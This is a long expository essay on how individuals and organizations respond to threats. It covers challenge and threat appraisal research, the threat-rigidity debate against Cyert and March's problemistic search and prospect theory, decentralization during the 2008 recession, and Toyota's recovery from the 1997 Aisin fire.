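How people respond to a danger depends on more than its size. President Kennedy's reasoning stayed fairly complex in 1962, when he had a secret agreement to work with, while General Lee's became much simpler as he ran out of men and supplies. Psychologists who study appraisal, a person's judgement of what a situation means for them, would look first at this difference in resources. They distinguish a challenge appraisal, in which people judge that they can meet a demand that matters to them, from a threat appraisal, in which they judge that they can't.

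### Stakes and resources

In their 1984 book *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping*, Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued that a person under stress makes a primary appraisal of what is at stake and a secondary appraisal of what they can do. Suppose two violinists want the same orchestra job equally badly, but one has played the audition piece for years and the other received the music two days ago. Their primary appraisals match, but only the second violinist has much reason to feel threatened. Similarly, two people who are equally worried about AI may differ in whether they feel able to affect the outcome.

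Jim Blascovich and Joe Tomaka turned this idea into the biopsychosocial model in 1996. The model covers tasks such as exams, speeches and matches, which matter to the person and usually involve other people's judgement (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025, *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes*). Demands include danger, uncertainty and effort, while resources include skill, knowledge, familiarity and support from others. People are in a challenge state if their resources seem to match or exceed the demands, and in a threat state if their resources seem to fall short. Most people are somewhere between the two extremes.

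Challenge and threat both involve high arousal, which is a problem for accounts that explain narrowing by arousal alone. Under Hull's formula, two equally aroused people with the same habits should be equally rigid, regardless of how able they feel to cope.

The biopsychosocial model also conflicts with the 1981 article over confidence. Staw and colleagues held that a threatened group closes ranks only if it expects to win, but in the biopsychosocial model such a group is closer to challenge than to threat. Both theories could be right, since a confident group might close ranks and also perform well, but evidence about "threat" in one theory isn't automatically evidence for the other.

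### How researchers measure the two states

The simplest way to tell challenge from threat is to ask people. *The effect of challenge and threat states on performance* (Moore, Vine and colleagues, 2012) used two standard questions, which ask people to rate from 1 to 6 how demanding they expect a task to be and how able they are to cope with it. The first rating is divided by the second, and a ratio above 1 indicates threat. Someone who answers 4 and 5 scores 0.8 (challenge), while someone who answers 4 and 3 scores 1.33 (threat).

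The ratio does not show how demanding the task is. Someone who rates demands at 1 and resources at 2 gets 0.5, and so does someone who rates them at 3 and 6, although the first person expects almost no difficulty. Some researchers subtract demands from resources instead, which gives these two people different scores (1 and 3).

People may also make these judgements without noticing, so many researchers measure the heart and blood vessels too. Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute. Total peripheral resistance is how strongly the blood vessels resist the flow:

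total peripheral resistance = 80 × mean arterial pressure / cardiac output

Researchers estimate mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, by adding the upper reading to twice the lower one and dividing by three. A reading of 120 over 75 gives 90. The factor of 80 converts vascular resistance into its usual unit, dyn·s/cm⁵. The invented figures below follow the two patterns described in *Overcoming the threat of anti-bias interventions*.

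| | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Cardiac output (litres per minute) | Total peripheral resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 90 | 5.0 | 1,440 |
| Challenge | 92 | 6.5 | about 1,132 |
| Threat | 100 | 5.0 | 1,600 |

In the challenge pattern, the heart pumps 30% more blood than at rest and resistance in the blood vessels falls by about a fifth, so more oxygen reaches the brain and muscles. In the threat pattern, resistance rises by a ninth and the heart pumps no more blood than at rest. Heart rate rises in both patterns, so a pounding heart shows that someone is engaged in a task but doesn't distinguish challenge from threat. Hase and colleagues add that threat releases more cortisol, a hormone that makes the stress response last longer.

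Researchers often combine the two measurements into one index, in which higher output and lower resistance both count towards challenge. Behnke and Kaczmarek (2018) doubt that this index is useful, because it carries the measurement error of both measurements and doesn't correspond to any single process in the body.

A bigger problem is that the questionnaires and the physiological measures barely agree. A 2019 review, also led by Hase, found only three studies that correlated the questionnaire score with the physiological index, and the correlations ranged from −.11 to .32. Either people don't know their own appraisals very well or the two methods measure different things.

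Challenge and threat may not be opposites. In *Challenge and threat*, Uphill and colleagues propose that a person can feel challenged, threatened, both or neither. Hase and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this view, in which presenting a task in terms of losses rather than gains raised people's threat ratings but left their challenge ratings unchanged.

### Effects on performance

Moore and colleagues tested the model on 127 students with no golf training, who each took six putts at a hole half the normal size. To make the task matter, the researchers promised a public leaderboard, cash prizes of up to £50 and an interview for anyone who did badly. They then told one group that the task was very difficult and that earlier participants had struggled. They told the other group that earlier participants had done well and encouraged its members to think of themselves as capable.

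The encouraged group putted more accurately. The ball hit the boundary 90 cm behind the hole on 32 putts, compared with 73 in the threat group. But the experiment had no control group, so it can't show whether encouragement helped or discouragement hurt.

The encouraged students also controlled their gaze better before each putt. Moore and colleagues had expected this because, according to one theory, people in a challenge state attend to what the task requires, while people in a threat state also attend to irrelevant things. This effect of threat is closer to distraction than to the loss of peripheral cues that Easterbrook described.

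Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, provide context for the golf result. Behnke and Kaczmarek combined 19 samples with 1,045 people, whose tasks included keyhole surgery, word puzzles, negotiation and netball. Hase and colleagues combined 62 newer studies with 7,418 people, most often doing mathematics or playing competitive video games. The table shows how each measure correlated with performance. The model predicts positive correlations for every measure except resistance.

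| Measure | 2018, as published | 2018, corrected for bias | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac output | .19 | .14 | .06 (not significant) |
| Total peripheral resistance | −.17 | −.13 | −.10 |
| Combined index | .21 | .10 | .10 |
| People's own ratings | not included | not included | .16 |

Behnke and Kaczmarek found clear signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Their corrected figures leave out extreme results and allow for the missing studies. The correction for the index seems about right, since the newer studies produced the same .10. In the 2025 analysis the signs of publication bias were mixed, and one method suggested that the estimates for the physiological measures were too low. Hase and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, which included studies that several of them had run.

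These effects are small. A correlation of .16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in performance, and one of .10 for about 1%. The evidence looks much stronger if we count significant results, as in the 2019 review, which found an advantage for challenge in 28 of 38 studies.

It's also unclear how much of the correlation is causal. A good player has reason to think her resources are sufficient, and would probably win even if she didn't. Jewiss, Runswick and Greenlees (2023), in *An examination of the challenge/threat state and sport-performance relationship*, point out that researchers often fail to control for past performance. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the index correlated .24 with performance when researchers only observed people, but .03 when they had tried to change people's states. Behnke and Kaczmarek suggest such attempts may interfere with the natural link between appraisal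 and physiology. In the golf experiment, the instructions made a difference, but students with more of the challenge pattern did not putt better (the correlation was −.06).

The most striking findings come from very small samples. In one experiment with young elite cricketers, all ten players in the challenge group completed a batting task, but only one of the ten in the threat group did. Blascovich and colleagues (2004) measured the index in 27 baseball and softball players as they gave a speech months before the season, and found that it correlated .46 with their later performance. Jewiss and colleagues (2024) did not replicate this result with 38 cricketers, although their 2023 study found the expected benefit in a single batting task.

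Threat can even go with better performance. Behnke and Kaczmarek's data include two experiments in which people learned to sort items into categories. Higher cardiac output went with better learning when a simple rule separated the categories (*r* = .33), but with much worse learning when people had to combine several kinds of information (*r* = −.67). The experiments had only 17 and 16 participants, so these figures are very rough, but they don't fit the idea that threat damages every kind of thinking.

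The task most like organizational work is negotiation. *An Integrative Framework of Stress, Attention, and Visuomotor Performance* describes a study in which people who appraised a complex negotiation as a threat reached worse deals. In one experiment in that study, the effect of appraisal depended on whether negotiators could gain on important points by conceding minor ones. Finding such trades requires looking beyond one's opening position, so threatened negotiators may have considered fewer possible deals. Or they may just have given in sooner.

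### Teaching people to reinterpret arousal

If appraisals affect performance, changing them should help. Moore's instructions changed how people saw the situation. Arousal reappraisal changes how they interpret their own bodily response, so that they see a racing heart as useful rather than as a sign of trouble.

In an early experiment with 28 students, Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues gave some of them a short statement before a GRE test, the American entrance exam for graduate study. The statement said that anxiety doesn't hurt performance on such tests and that "your arousal could be helping you do well". The students who received it did better than the others on the math section but not on the verbal section.

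*Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) pooled 35 randomized studies of this and similar methods, with 5,638 participants. The average benefit was 0.23 standard deviations, which fell to 0.14 after correction for apparently missing studies. At 0.14, the average person who receives the training would do better than about 56% of those who don't. The likely range for the effect in a new study ran from a small harm (−0.18) to a moderate benefit (0.65). Benefits tended to be larger for speeches, negotiations and other public tasks than for written ones, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = .064).

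Several trials much larger than Jamieson's found no benefit. Ott tested 496 people and found that reappraisal had no effect on their intelligence test scores. Jacobs found that it made 232 people slightly worse at mathematics, or at least did not help them. These trials test the same idea as the first experiment, though Bosshard and Gomez don't present them as replications of it. One of the positive results is also doubtful, because a darts experiment counted as a success in the pooled data showed no significant effect once its researchers allowed for how well people threw beforehand.

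It is also uncertain whether reappraisal works mainly by producing the challenge pattern in the heart and blood vessels. Bosshard and Gomez cite an earlier meta-analysis in which reappraisal methods made people feel slightly less stressed but had no significant effect on their physiology.

One of the more rigorous trials, *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context*, trained competitive video game players for two weeks to think differently about stress. The researchers published their plan in advance and collected data from 300 players. Hase and colleagues report that the researchers found no relationship between players' challenge or threat states and their performance.

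Reappraisal also can't supply resources that people lack. The violinist who received the music two days ago may be right to feel unprepared, and she might do better to ask for a later audition than to tell herself her nerves are helping.

### Threat and opportunity labels in organizations

Management researchers draw a similar distinction between threats and opportunities. In 1987 Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson argued that decision makers label an issue a threat when it looks negative, likely to bring loss and hard to control, and an opportunity when it looks positive, likely to bring gain and controllable. *Strategic Issues*, a review of research on how managers interpret such issues, calls this the most widely used way of categorizing them. In Lazarus and Folkman's terms, the prospect of loss is part of primary appraisal, and control is part of secondary appraisal.

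The two schemes don't match exactly. If a retailer expects to lose a tenth of its sales to a new competitor but has the cash and staff to respond, its managers could feel challenged in the psychologists' sense. In Dutton and Jackson's scheme, the issue is mixed because it is negative but controllable.

Dutton and Jackson tested their idea in *Discerning Threats and Opportunities* (1988). They first identified the features that managers associate with threats and with opportunities, then showed in an experiment that these features lead people to apply the corresponding label. How much each feature matters may depend on where managers come from. Barr and Glynn (2004) surveyed 276 Americans and people from other countries, and found that controllability mattered more to people from cultures less comfortable with uncertainty.

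Managers may also assess issues more deliberately than these labels suggest. In *Toward an integrative cartography of two strategic issue diagnosis frameworks*, Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa (2008) contrast the labels, which they treat as largely automatic and emotional, with an approach in which managers judge how urgent an issue is and how feasible it would be to resolve. Judging feasibility is close to secondary appraisal, but managers can discuss and check that judgement.

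Calling an issue an opportunity doesn't necessarily reverse the effects of calling it a threat. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, which separated likely losses from control-reducing threats, found that threats had the predicted effects on organizations' actions but opportunities did not. An executive who calls a crisis an opportunity may therefore change very little about how the organization responds.

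Demands can also come from success. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five young Australian companies that grew rapidly around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. Much of the companies' stress came from inside and had little to do with the economy, and it was often positive stress (eustress). The researchers base their model of how organizations respond to stress on Lazarus and Folkman's theory. They also suggest that rigidity can cause crisis as well as result from it, because managers who handle employees' performance inflexibly are likely to create more stress.

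But all five companies were growing fast, so their stress may have felt positive because they were succeeding. To show whether the appraisal made any difference, a study would also need companies that faced similar demands but had worse results.

### From individuals to organizations

Most of the evidence on challenge and threat comes from individuals doing set tasks for a few minutes. Moore and colleagues recorded students' physiology for one minute after the instructions, and participants in the 2025 meta-analysis were under 22 on average. Exams and sports seasons last longer, but the researcher still decides what counts as doing well, whereas managers in a crisis often have to work out what the task is.

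None of these studies shows that an organization has an appraisal. Researchers could give the demand and resource questions to a company's managers and average the answers. But if the finance director scores 0.6 because the company has plenty of cash, and the chief engineer scores 1.6 because she knows the product can't be repaired, their average of 1.1 describes neither of them. If the finance director makes the decision, the engineer's appraisal may not affect it. Managers' public statements are a poor substitute, since a manager may call something a threat simply to win a bigger budget.

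A challenge appraisal also doesn't guarantee that people will consider many alternatives. The psychologists mostly measured performance and hardly ever counted the alternatives people considered. Kennedy's confident advisers before the Bay of Pigs would probably have rated their resources as equal to the task, so they would have counted as challenged on the two-question scale.

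## Why the prospect of loss can widen the search for alternatives

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) deals directly with when organizations look for alternatives, unlike research on challenge and threat. It argues that disappointing results start a search for something better. If this is right, bad news should make an organization question its habits, nearly the opposite of what threat-rigidity predicts.

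### Problemistic search

Cyert and March thought that organizations set an aspiration level, a result they would consider good enough. As long as they meet it, they mostly leave things alone rather than keep looking for the best course of action. When performance falls below that level, managers begin what Cyert and March called problemistic search, a search for a way to fix that particular shortfall.

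The search starts close to the problem and to current practice. If one branch of a bakery chain misses its sales target, the manager will probably look first at that branch's prices and staff. If changing them doesn't help, head office may consider new products, then selling through supermarkets, and eventually closing shops. The search stops at the first solution that seems good enough.

The best argument for this theory is that searching for alternatives takes resources, and nobody has a reason to spend them when the organization is succeeding. People who benefit from current practice can point to good results whenever someone proposes a change. They can't do that when results fall short, so a profitable firm may well resist change more than one that is losing money.

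The early stages of problemistic search look a lot like rigidity. *Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat* (1994) similarly suggests that organizations meet familiar threats with ready-made responses in a predictable order. Staw and colleagues expected that if those responses failed, the threat would grow and cause more narrowing, whereas Cyert and March expected the search to widen. To tell which prediction is right, researchers would have to follow an organization through several failed responses.

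An organization can also stop searching without finding a solution, because it lowers its aspirations. Cyert and March described the new aspiration level as a weighted average of the old one, the organization's recent performance and the performance of comparable organizations. Suppose a firm aimed for a 10% profit margin but earned 6%, while its competitors earned 7%. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new target is 8.2%. The shortfall has shrunk from 4 points to 2.2, although the firm is doing no better. A slow decline may therefore provoke less search than a sudden drop of the same size.

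### Prospect theory, and why risk is not the same as search

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also predicts that losses make people bolder. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current position, and each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated these values:

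value of gaining *x* = *x*^0.88

value of losing *x* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

A hypothetical company can sell a failing division now at a sure loss of £50 million. If it keeps the division, it has an even chance of losing nothing or £100 million. The average loss is the same either way. The table shows the values the formulas give for this choice and for a matching choice between gains.

| | A certain 50 | An even chance of 100 or nothing |
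|---|---|---|
| Losses | −70 | −65 |
| Gains | 31 | 29 |

The company should prefer to gamble when it faces a loss and to take the certain amount when it faces a gain. The exponent of 0.88 produces both preferences, because it makes the second £50 million count for less than the first. The factor of 2.25 applies to both losses equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It explains why most people refuse an even bet to win or lose the same amount.

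These figures leave out the theory's probability weights, which reflect people's tendency to overweight small chances. At even odds, including the weights would make the gamble look slightly better still. But they can reverse the prediction when a loss is unlikely and very large. If the choice is between losing 50 for certain and a 5% chance of losing 1,000, the 1992 weights treat the 5% as about 11%. The gamble is then worth about −109, and people should accept the certain loss of 50, much as they do when they buy insurance. So prospect theory doesn't always predict that people facing a loss will take risks.

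Even when the prospect of loss makes organizations take more risk, they don't necessarily consider more alternatives. In the example, the risky choice is to keep the division, which is also the habitual one. A board could stake the company on the only plan it has discussed, or compare ten plans and pick the safest. Prospect theory describes how people choose between options they already have, not how they find new ones. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (2006) that potential losses make managers search more broadly, but they base this on March's work on search and Kahneman's earlier work on attention rather than on prospect theory.

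De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, complains that researchers have mostly tried to settle the dispute between Cyert and March's theory and threat-rigidity by measuring risk taking. Risk taking is easier to observe than restricted information, but it is rare in organizations, where most behavior is conservative. He also doubts that prospect theory fits managers very well. In a typical experiment, people read the options and odds and have to choose. Managers can usually wait and learn more, and they often have to win over colleagues before taking a risk. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learn the odds from experience take different risks from people who read them.

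### From the aspiration level to the survival point

Managers seem to have two conflicting intuitions about risk. According to George and colleagues, the managers whom March and Zur Shapira interviewed agreed that missing a target justifies taking more risk and that a strong position calls for less. But they also thought risk was more acceptable when an organization had plenty of assets and wasn't losing control of its future. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) concluded that managers pay little attention to the probabilities of outcomes and a lot to critical performance targets. They also found that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling.

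March and Shapira's 1992 model accommodates both intuitions. It has two reference points, an aspiration level and a survival point such as bankruptcy, and managers attend to only one at a time. In De Schryver's version, they attend to the nearer one and take more risk the further they are from it.

A hypothetical firm aims to hold £100 million in reserves and goes bankrupt if they reach zero. It loses £50 million twice.

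| Reserves (£ million) | Distance from target | Distance from bankruptcy | Managers attend to | Risk taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 above | 110 | the target | low |
| 60 | 40 below | 60 | the target | high |
| 10 | 90 below | 10 | bankruptcy | low |

The first loss makes the managers bolder because they want to get back to their target, but the second, equally large, makes them cautious because one more mistake could put the firm out of business. This could explain why some researchers find that trouble leads to risk taking and others find the opposite.

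The prediction depends heavily on what managers focus on. If the managers with £10 million left are still thinking about their target, they are £90 million short of it and should take more risk than ever. A researcher who infers their focus from their behaviour can therefore explain either outcome. Ross (*Aspirations or survival*, 2021) avoided this problem by controlling what participants focused on in four randomized studies. In the first, people who focused on an aspiration level chose the risky option more often when below it than when above it.

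The evidence from real organizations is harder to interpret. Miller and Chen (2004), in *Variable organizational risk preferences*, ran the first tests of the model on organizational data. They found that which variables affected risk, and by how much, depended on the level of performance, but the signs of the effects did not. This fits the idea that managers attend to different things as their results change. It less clearly supports the idea that a decline raises risk taking at one level of performance and lowers it at another.

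People in the same organization can also have different targets. Suppose one director of the firm wants £100 million in reserves and another is content with £55 million. When reserves fall to £60 million, the first wants to take a risk and the second sees no need. De Schryver, who extends the model in this way, points out that they may postpone the decision, but the disagreement will last as long as reserves stay between their two targets. He thinks the rival theories predict different endings to such disagreements: in Cyert and March's theory people reach a consensus, while under threat-rigidity one person or group imposes its view. If he is right, researchers could learn more from watching how managers settle an argument than from counting the risks they take.

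In 2007, Katsuhiko Shimizu proposed a simpler division, which De Schryver describes and criticizes. Shimizu applied Cyert and March's theory to small losses, threat-rigidity to large ones, and prospect theory, which predicts risk taking, to both. Risk taking should then rise as performance worsens, but more and more slowly, because rigidity increasingly offsets the urge to gamble. He found this pattern in publicly held American firms' decisions to sell off parts of their business.

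De Schryver objects that Staw and colleagues meant their theory to cover any threat, not just threats to survival. He also cites Theresa Lant and Amy Hurley, who argued that managers typically persist with a failing strategy when they are close to their aspiration level, because they think better execution will close the gap. If so, some of the strongest rigidity would appear after small losses, where Shimizu doesn't expect it.

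### Likely losses and control-reducing threats

The 2001 study by Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber also offers a way to reconcile the theories. It found that organizations acted externally when they expected to lose resources and internally when they expected to lose control. Managers who face a likely loss can at least roughly state the possible outcomes and their chances, as in prospect theory. When a threat reduces their control, they can't tell what effect their actions will have, so threat-rigidity should apply.

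A charity that expects its largest donor to leave faces a likely loss, and it might respond by approaching new donors. If a government gives a new regulator broad, vague powers over charities, the same charity faces a control-reducing threat. It can't do much about the regulator, so it may tighten its internal controls, for example by requiring the director's approval for every public statement.

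*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* tested this idea by comparing two models. In one, threats lead directly to particular actions. In the other, the response also depends on the organization's characteristics. Both kinds of effect appeared for threats.

Distinguishing lost resources from lost control is probably the most useful way to reconcile the theories, because it lets researchers predict an organization's response in advance. But acting outward doesn't require a wide search. A firm that reacts to every competitor by cutting prices is acting outward from habit, and a firm can also do something new by acting inward, such as abolishing its departments. The results therefore show more clearly where organizations act than whether they consider more alternatives.

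The two kinds of threat also tend to occur together, as they probably did in the 2008 financial crisis. George and colleagues report that managers' ratings of the two correlated between .50 and .56 in earlier studies, including the 2001 one.

The reconciliation also means threat-rigidity explains fewer cases than its authors intended. Penn Central's dwindling cash and the *Saturday Evening Post*'s falling circulation, two of the 1981 article's examples of rigidity, seem closer to likely losses. George and colleagues reply that the studies behind the 1981 model mostly concerned chaotic conditions that organizations couldn't control. They also accept that prospect theory's predictions resemble those of threat-rigidity when losses and uncertainty are extreme.

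*Decision Making in Individual and Team Contexts* (Major, 1992) gives a further reason to doubt that a lack of control makes people rigid. Major had 70 individuals and 41 four-person teams make decisions in a computer simulation, which she presented in terms of either gains or losses. She expected people who felt in control to take risks either way, and people who felt little control to be cautious about gains but bold about losses. The results for individuals supported this, whereas rigidity would have made those with little control cautious about losses too. In teams, however, perceived control didn't change the effect of the presentation, while cohesion did. Control in this experiment meant only people's influence over their chance of making a correct decision, which is much narrower than an organization's power over its own affairs.

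### Threats to legitimacy

George and colleagues extended the 2001 distinction to legitimacy, meaning whether others see an organization's practices as proper. They propose that managers who expect to lose resources along with legitimacy will depart from accepted practice because they have less to lose by doing so, while managers who expect to lose control will copy respected organizations. They predict the reverse for opportunities.

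One of their examples of lost resources is the University of Wisconsin System, which responded to falling state funding by adding "qualitative narratives" to its budget requests, a clear break with normal budgeting. They also give an example of lost control, in which pharmacists responded to a challenge to their professional autonomy by behaving in ways their profession approved of.

When managers can't tell which kind of threat they face, George and colleagues expect them to make both a real change for whoever has more power over them and a symbolic one for whoever has less. If a theatre's main funder threatens its grant and a weaker professional body threatens its independence, the theatre might stage unconventional productions to win back money while formally adopting the professional body's code of conduct.

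George and colleagues offer no new data, and they assigned the examples to each category after the outcomes were known. Eastern European firms after the fall of communism appear in both categories. Some lost their Soviet markets and formed risky new networks, which George and colleagues treat as a response to lost resources. They treat other firms' copying of Western companies as an attempt to regain control.

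The second group also shows how much the meaning of rigidity has changed. Staw and colleagues call an organization rigid when it repeats what it has learned, while George and colleagues call it rigid when it does what other organizations in its field consider normal. A formerly state-owned factory that adopts a Western management structure is rigid only in George and colleagues' sense, because it is conforming to others but abandoning nearly everything it used to do.

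### A contradiction that remains open

Sarkar and Osiyevskyy (2018), in *Organizational change and rigidity during crisis*, reviewed three decades of research on "existential crises", which threaten a business's continuity. They concluded that researchers still hadn't established when such crises lead organizations to change and when they reinforce habits, though there is evidence for both. They proposed a typology of crises, which should help if studies disagree because they examined different kinds of crisis.

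*Thriving on adversity* (Osiyevskyy, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses the same research to advise leaders on encouraging entrepreneurial behaviour in a crisis. This advice assumes that leaders can influence whether their organizations widen or narrow their search for alternatives.

The 2018 review also divides an organization's response into three stages: understanding the crisis, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A newspaper's editors might never notice that readers were moving online, or notice and choose to keep printing, or decide on a digital edition that the staff never manage to produce. A researcher who looked only at what the newspaper published would call it rigid in all three cases, even though in the third the editors may have searched widely and chosen something new.

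## Crises that led organizations to change

An organization can respond boldly to a threat in one respect and rigidly in another. Clark Gilbert, a management researcher, found this at eight newspapers threatened by the internet in his 2005 study *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, which drew on 62 interviews. As the threat grew, the newspapers became much more willing to spend money on online news, but they ran the new business like the old one.

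### Newspapers that spent more and changed little

Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where money and staff go, from routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes that use those resources. A newspaper would show resource rigidity if it underfunded its website because readers and advertisers pay for print, while the website at first earns little. Even a newspaper that funded its website generously could show routine rigidity, by giving it one deadline a day and the same editors and advertising salespeople as the print edition.

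Once managers saw the internet as a threat to their main business, they overcame the resource rigidity by moving money and staff online, where spending rose by as much as 400%. This doesn't fit the 1981 model's prediction that threatened organizations conserve resources. But the newspapers' routines changed much as Staw and colleagues would have expected. Authority moved to headquarters, managers ran fewer experiments, and the websites largely copied the print business.

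The spending may have caused some of the rigidity. Directors who multiply a budget by five will probably want a firm plan and close supervision, and the easiest plan to write is an online version of a business they already understand. If so, authority moved upwards partly because the investment was large, and might have done so even if nobody had been afraid.

The less rigid ventures Gilbert studied brought in people from outside the newspaper business, and their parent companies set them up as separate organizations. The people running them could treat the internet as an opportunity, while the parent companies still saw it as a threat and kept funding the ventures. Calling something an opportunity seems to change little by itself, but these ventures also had different staff and some freedom from the parent companies' procedures.

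Eight newspapers in one industry are enough to suggest a theory but not to test it well. The newspapers weren't randomly assigned to separate their ventures, so those that did may have been less rigid to begin with. Many companies also spent heavily on the internet in the late 1990s because investors were excited about it, so fear may not fully explain the newspapers' spending.

Gilbert's distinction still removes part of the conflict between threat-rigidity and the theories in which losses lead to search or risk taking. The same threat can make a company spend more freely and follow its existing routines more closely. Whether these newspapers appear flexible or rigid therefore depends on whether a researcher looks only at their investment or only at their websites.

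### Firms that had delegated power before the Great Recession

Threat may shift authority to headquarters, which could help or hurt a firm. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compared manufacturers whose plant managers had different amounts of power before the recession of 2008 and 2009.

They used two sets of data. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized firms in ten countries and asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on new products, marketing and hiring. The managers didn't know their answers were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how the firms were performing. The sales analysis covered 1,330 of these firms. The other data came from a United States Census Bureau survey and covered about 8,800 plants, whose managers reported in 2010 how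 things had worked in 2005.

Aghion and colleagues measured the severity of the recession mainly by whether exports had fallen in a firm's industry and country. Where exports had fallen, sales fell 8.2% a year at decentralized firms and 11.8% at centralized ones. Over three years, that compounds to losses of about 23% and 31%. Where exports had not fallen, the two groups did about equally well. The American plants showed nearly the same pattern: the advantage of decentralization was 3.5 percentage points larger in the industries the recession hit.

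Decentralized and centralized firms had grown at similar rates before the crisis. The gap opened in 2008 and closed after roughly five years, so decentralized firms don't seem to have been better run in general. In the hardest-hit industries, decentralized plants also did better than centralized plants of the same company. Some other difference between firms could still explain the gap, but it would have to be one that helped only in a bad recession.

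The paper's explanation rests on a simple model of headquarters and a local manager:

net gain from centralization = *P* × (1 − *α*) × *k* − *C*

Here *α* is the chance that the manager's favourite action is also the most profitable one, and *k* is what the firm loses when it isn't. *P* is the chance that headquarters can tell from early results which action the manager took, and so correct a bad one. *C* is the cost of getting those results. The figures below are invented, with *α* at 0.6, *C* at 1, and all sums of money in millions of pounds.

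| | *P* | *k* | Net gain from centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.5 | 10 | +1.0 |
| Crisis that only sharpens conflicts of interest | 0.5 | 15 | +2.0 |
| Crisis that also makes results hard to interpret | 0.1 | 15 | −0.4 |

A crisis can sharpen conflict between headquarters and plant managers, because the managers resist closures and redundancies that would save the firm. Headquarters then has a good reason to take control that doesn't involve rigidity. But if customers and products are changing quickly, headquarters can't tell a bad decision from bad luck, and the plant manager knows more than headquarters does.

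Aghion and colleagues counted how many products American plants added or dropped between censuses to see which effect was larger. Decentralized plants did relatively better in industries where this turnover rose most. Controlling for turnover reduced the estimated benefit of decentralization in industries with falling exports by about a quarter, and the remaining estimate was no longer statistically significant. Turbulence therefore seems to explain some of the benefit, but most of it remains unexplained.

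Decentralized firms also improved their productivity relative to centralized ones in the hardest-hit industries, which counts against the idea that only headquarters can impose the necessary cost cuts. The American and international data both showed the same pattern for profitability, but only the American result was statistically significant.

This evidence concerns whether centralization helps firms in a crisis, but not whether a crisis causes them to centralize. The researchers used each firm's structure before the recession to predict its later sales, so the design depends on firms being slow to change. They estimated that between 71% and 97% of a firm's difference from the average carried over from one year to the next, which would leave about 35% to 90% of it after three years. They think measurement errors make the lower figure too low and managers' faulty memories make the higher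 one too high.

Aghion and colleagues are cautious about changes during the crisis, saying only that firms hit by large shocks "appear more likely to decentralize". This is compatible with Stoker and colleagues' finding that managers became more directive. For example, a plant manager may gain the power to launch products without asking headquarters and, in the same month, start supervising her own workers more closely.

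DuPont's managers disagreed about whether to centralize or decentralize during the recession of 1920–21, in an example Aghion and colleagues take from the historian Alfred Chandler. Early in 1920 a committee of young managers proposed giving each product line its own management. Senior managers objected that the company would lose efficiency. By 1921 DuPont was losing money on everything except explosives. One executive then asked for a "dictator" with full authority to meet the crisis, while another argued for decentralization. In September 1921 the company gave the head of each department full responsibility for his business, subject to the executive committee.

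DuPont's plan to decentralize was already more than a year old when the crisis weakened the case for keeping the existing structure. The episode resembles the problemistic search that Cyert and March described, except that the executives had already found the solution and rejected it. Even in the crisis, they agreed to it only after several months of argument and heavy losses.

### The 1997 fire at Aisin

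Early on Saturday, 1 February 1997, a fire broke out at an Aisin Seiki factory that made 32,500 proportioning valves a day, and it destroyed the production lines. These valves control the pressure on a car's rear brakes, and Aisin made nearly all of Toyota's. Some of the special machinery could take months to replace, but Toyota held only two or three days' stock of the valves because it followed just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before a factory needs them.

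In *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) reconstructed the recovery by interviewing managers at six of the companies. Nearly all of Toyota's plants stood idle on 4 and 5 February. The first reopened on 6 February, and by the 10th all were running again, together making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, close to the planned 15,500. Other firms were making most of the valves, and a week later Aisin itself was still producing less than a tenth of what its customers needed.

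Aisin tightened control immediately. It set up an emergency unit at 5:30 a.m., while the lines were still burning, and an hour later divided it into teams for production, materials, customers and general affairs. The unit decided which companies to approach and what to ask them for. Aisin also kept responsibility for final assembly and inspection, a sensible precaution with brakes.

But each outside company decided whether to help and how. Sixty-two agreed, and many others declined because they thought their equipment or skills inadequate. Denso, the group's largest supplier, made valves in its own factories and sent some of its other work elsewhere. Taiho Kogyo split the job with 11 of its suppliers. Kayaba made no valves itself and passed the work to three small specialists, one of which had six employees. Brother Industries, a sewing-machine maker, helped although it had never made a car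 part.

The other companies had to use their own judgement because Aisin couldn't tell them enough. Aisin began faxing design drawings on the Sunday, but these lacked details that a newcomer needed. Its engineers knew how to make valves on the machines that had burned, whereas the other companies had general-purpose machines. Aisin installed 250 telephones and 300 mobile phones within days but still couldn't keep up with the calls. On the first evening, someone at Aisin told Taiho that the main shortage was of a different part.

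According to the 1981 model, this kind of overload should restrict information. The companies worked around it by exchanging solutions. Denso's engineers rewrote Aisin's drawings to suit general-purpose machines, and Aisin passed the new versions on. Aisin also held meetings where companies compared technical problems. Companies could ignore the advice, and Taiho rejected five of six proposed design changes because they didn't suit its equipment.

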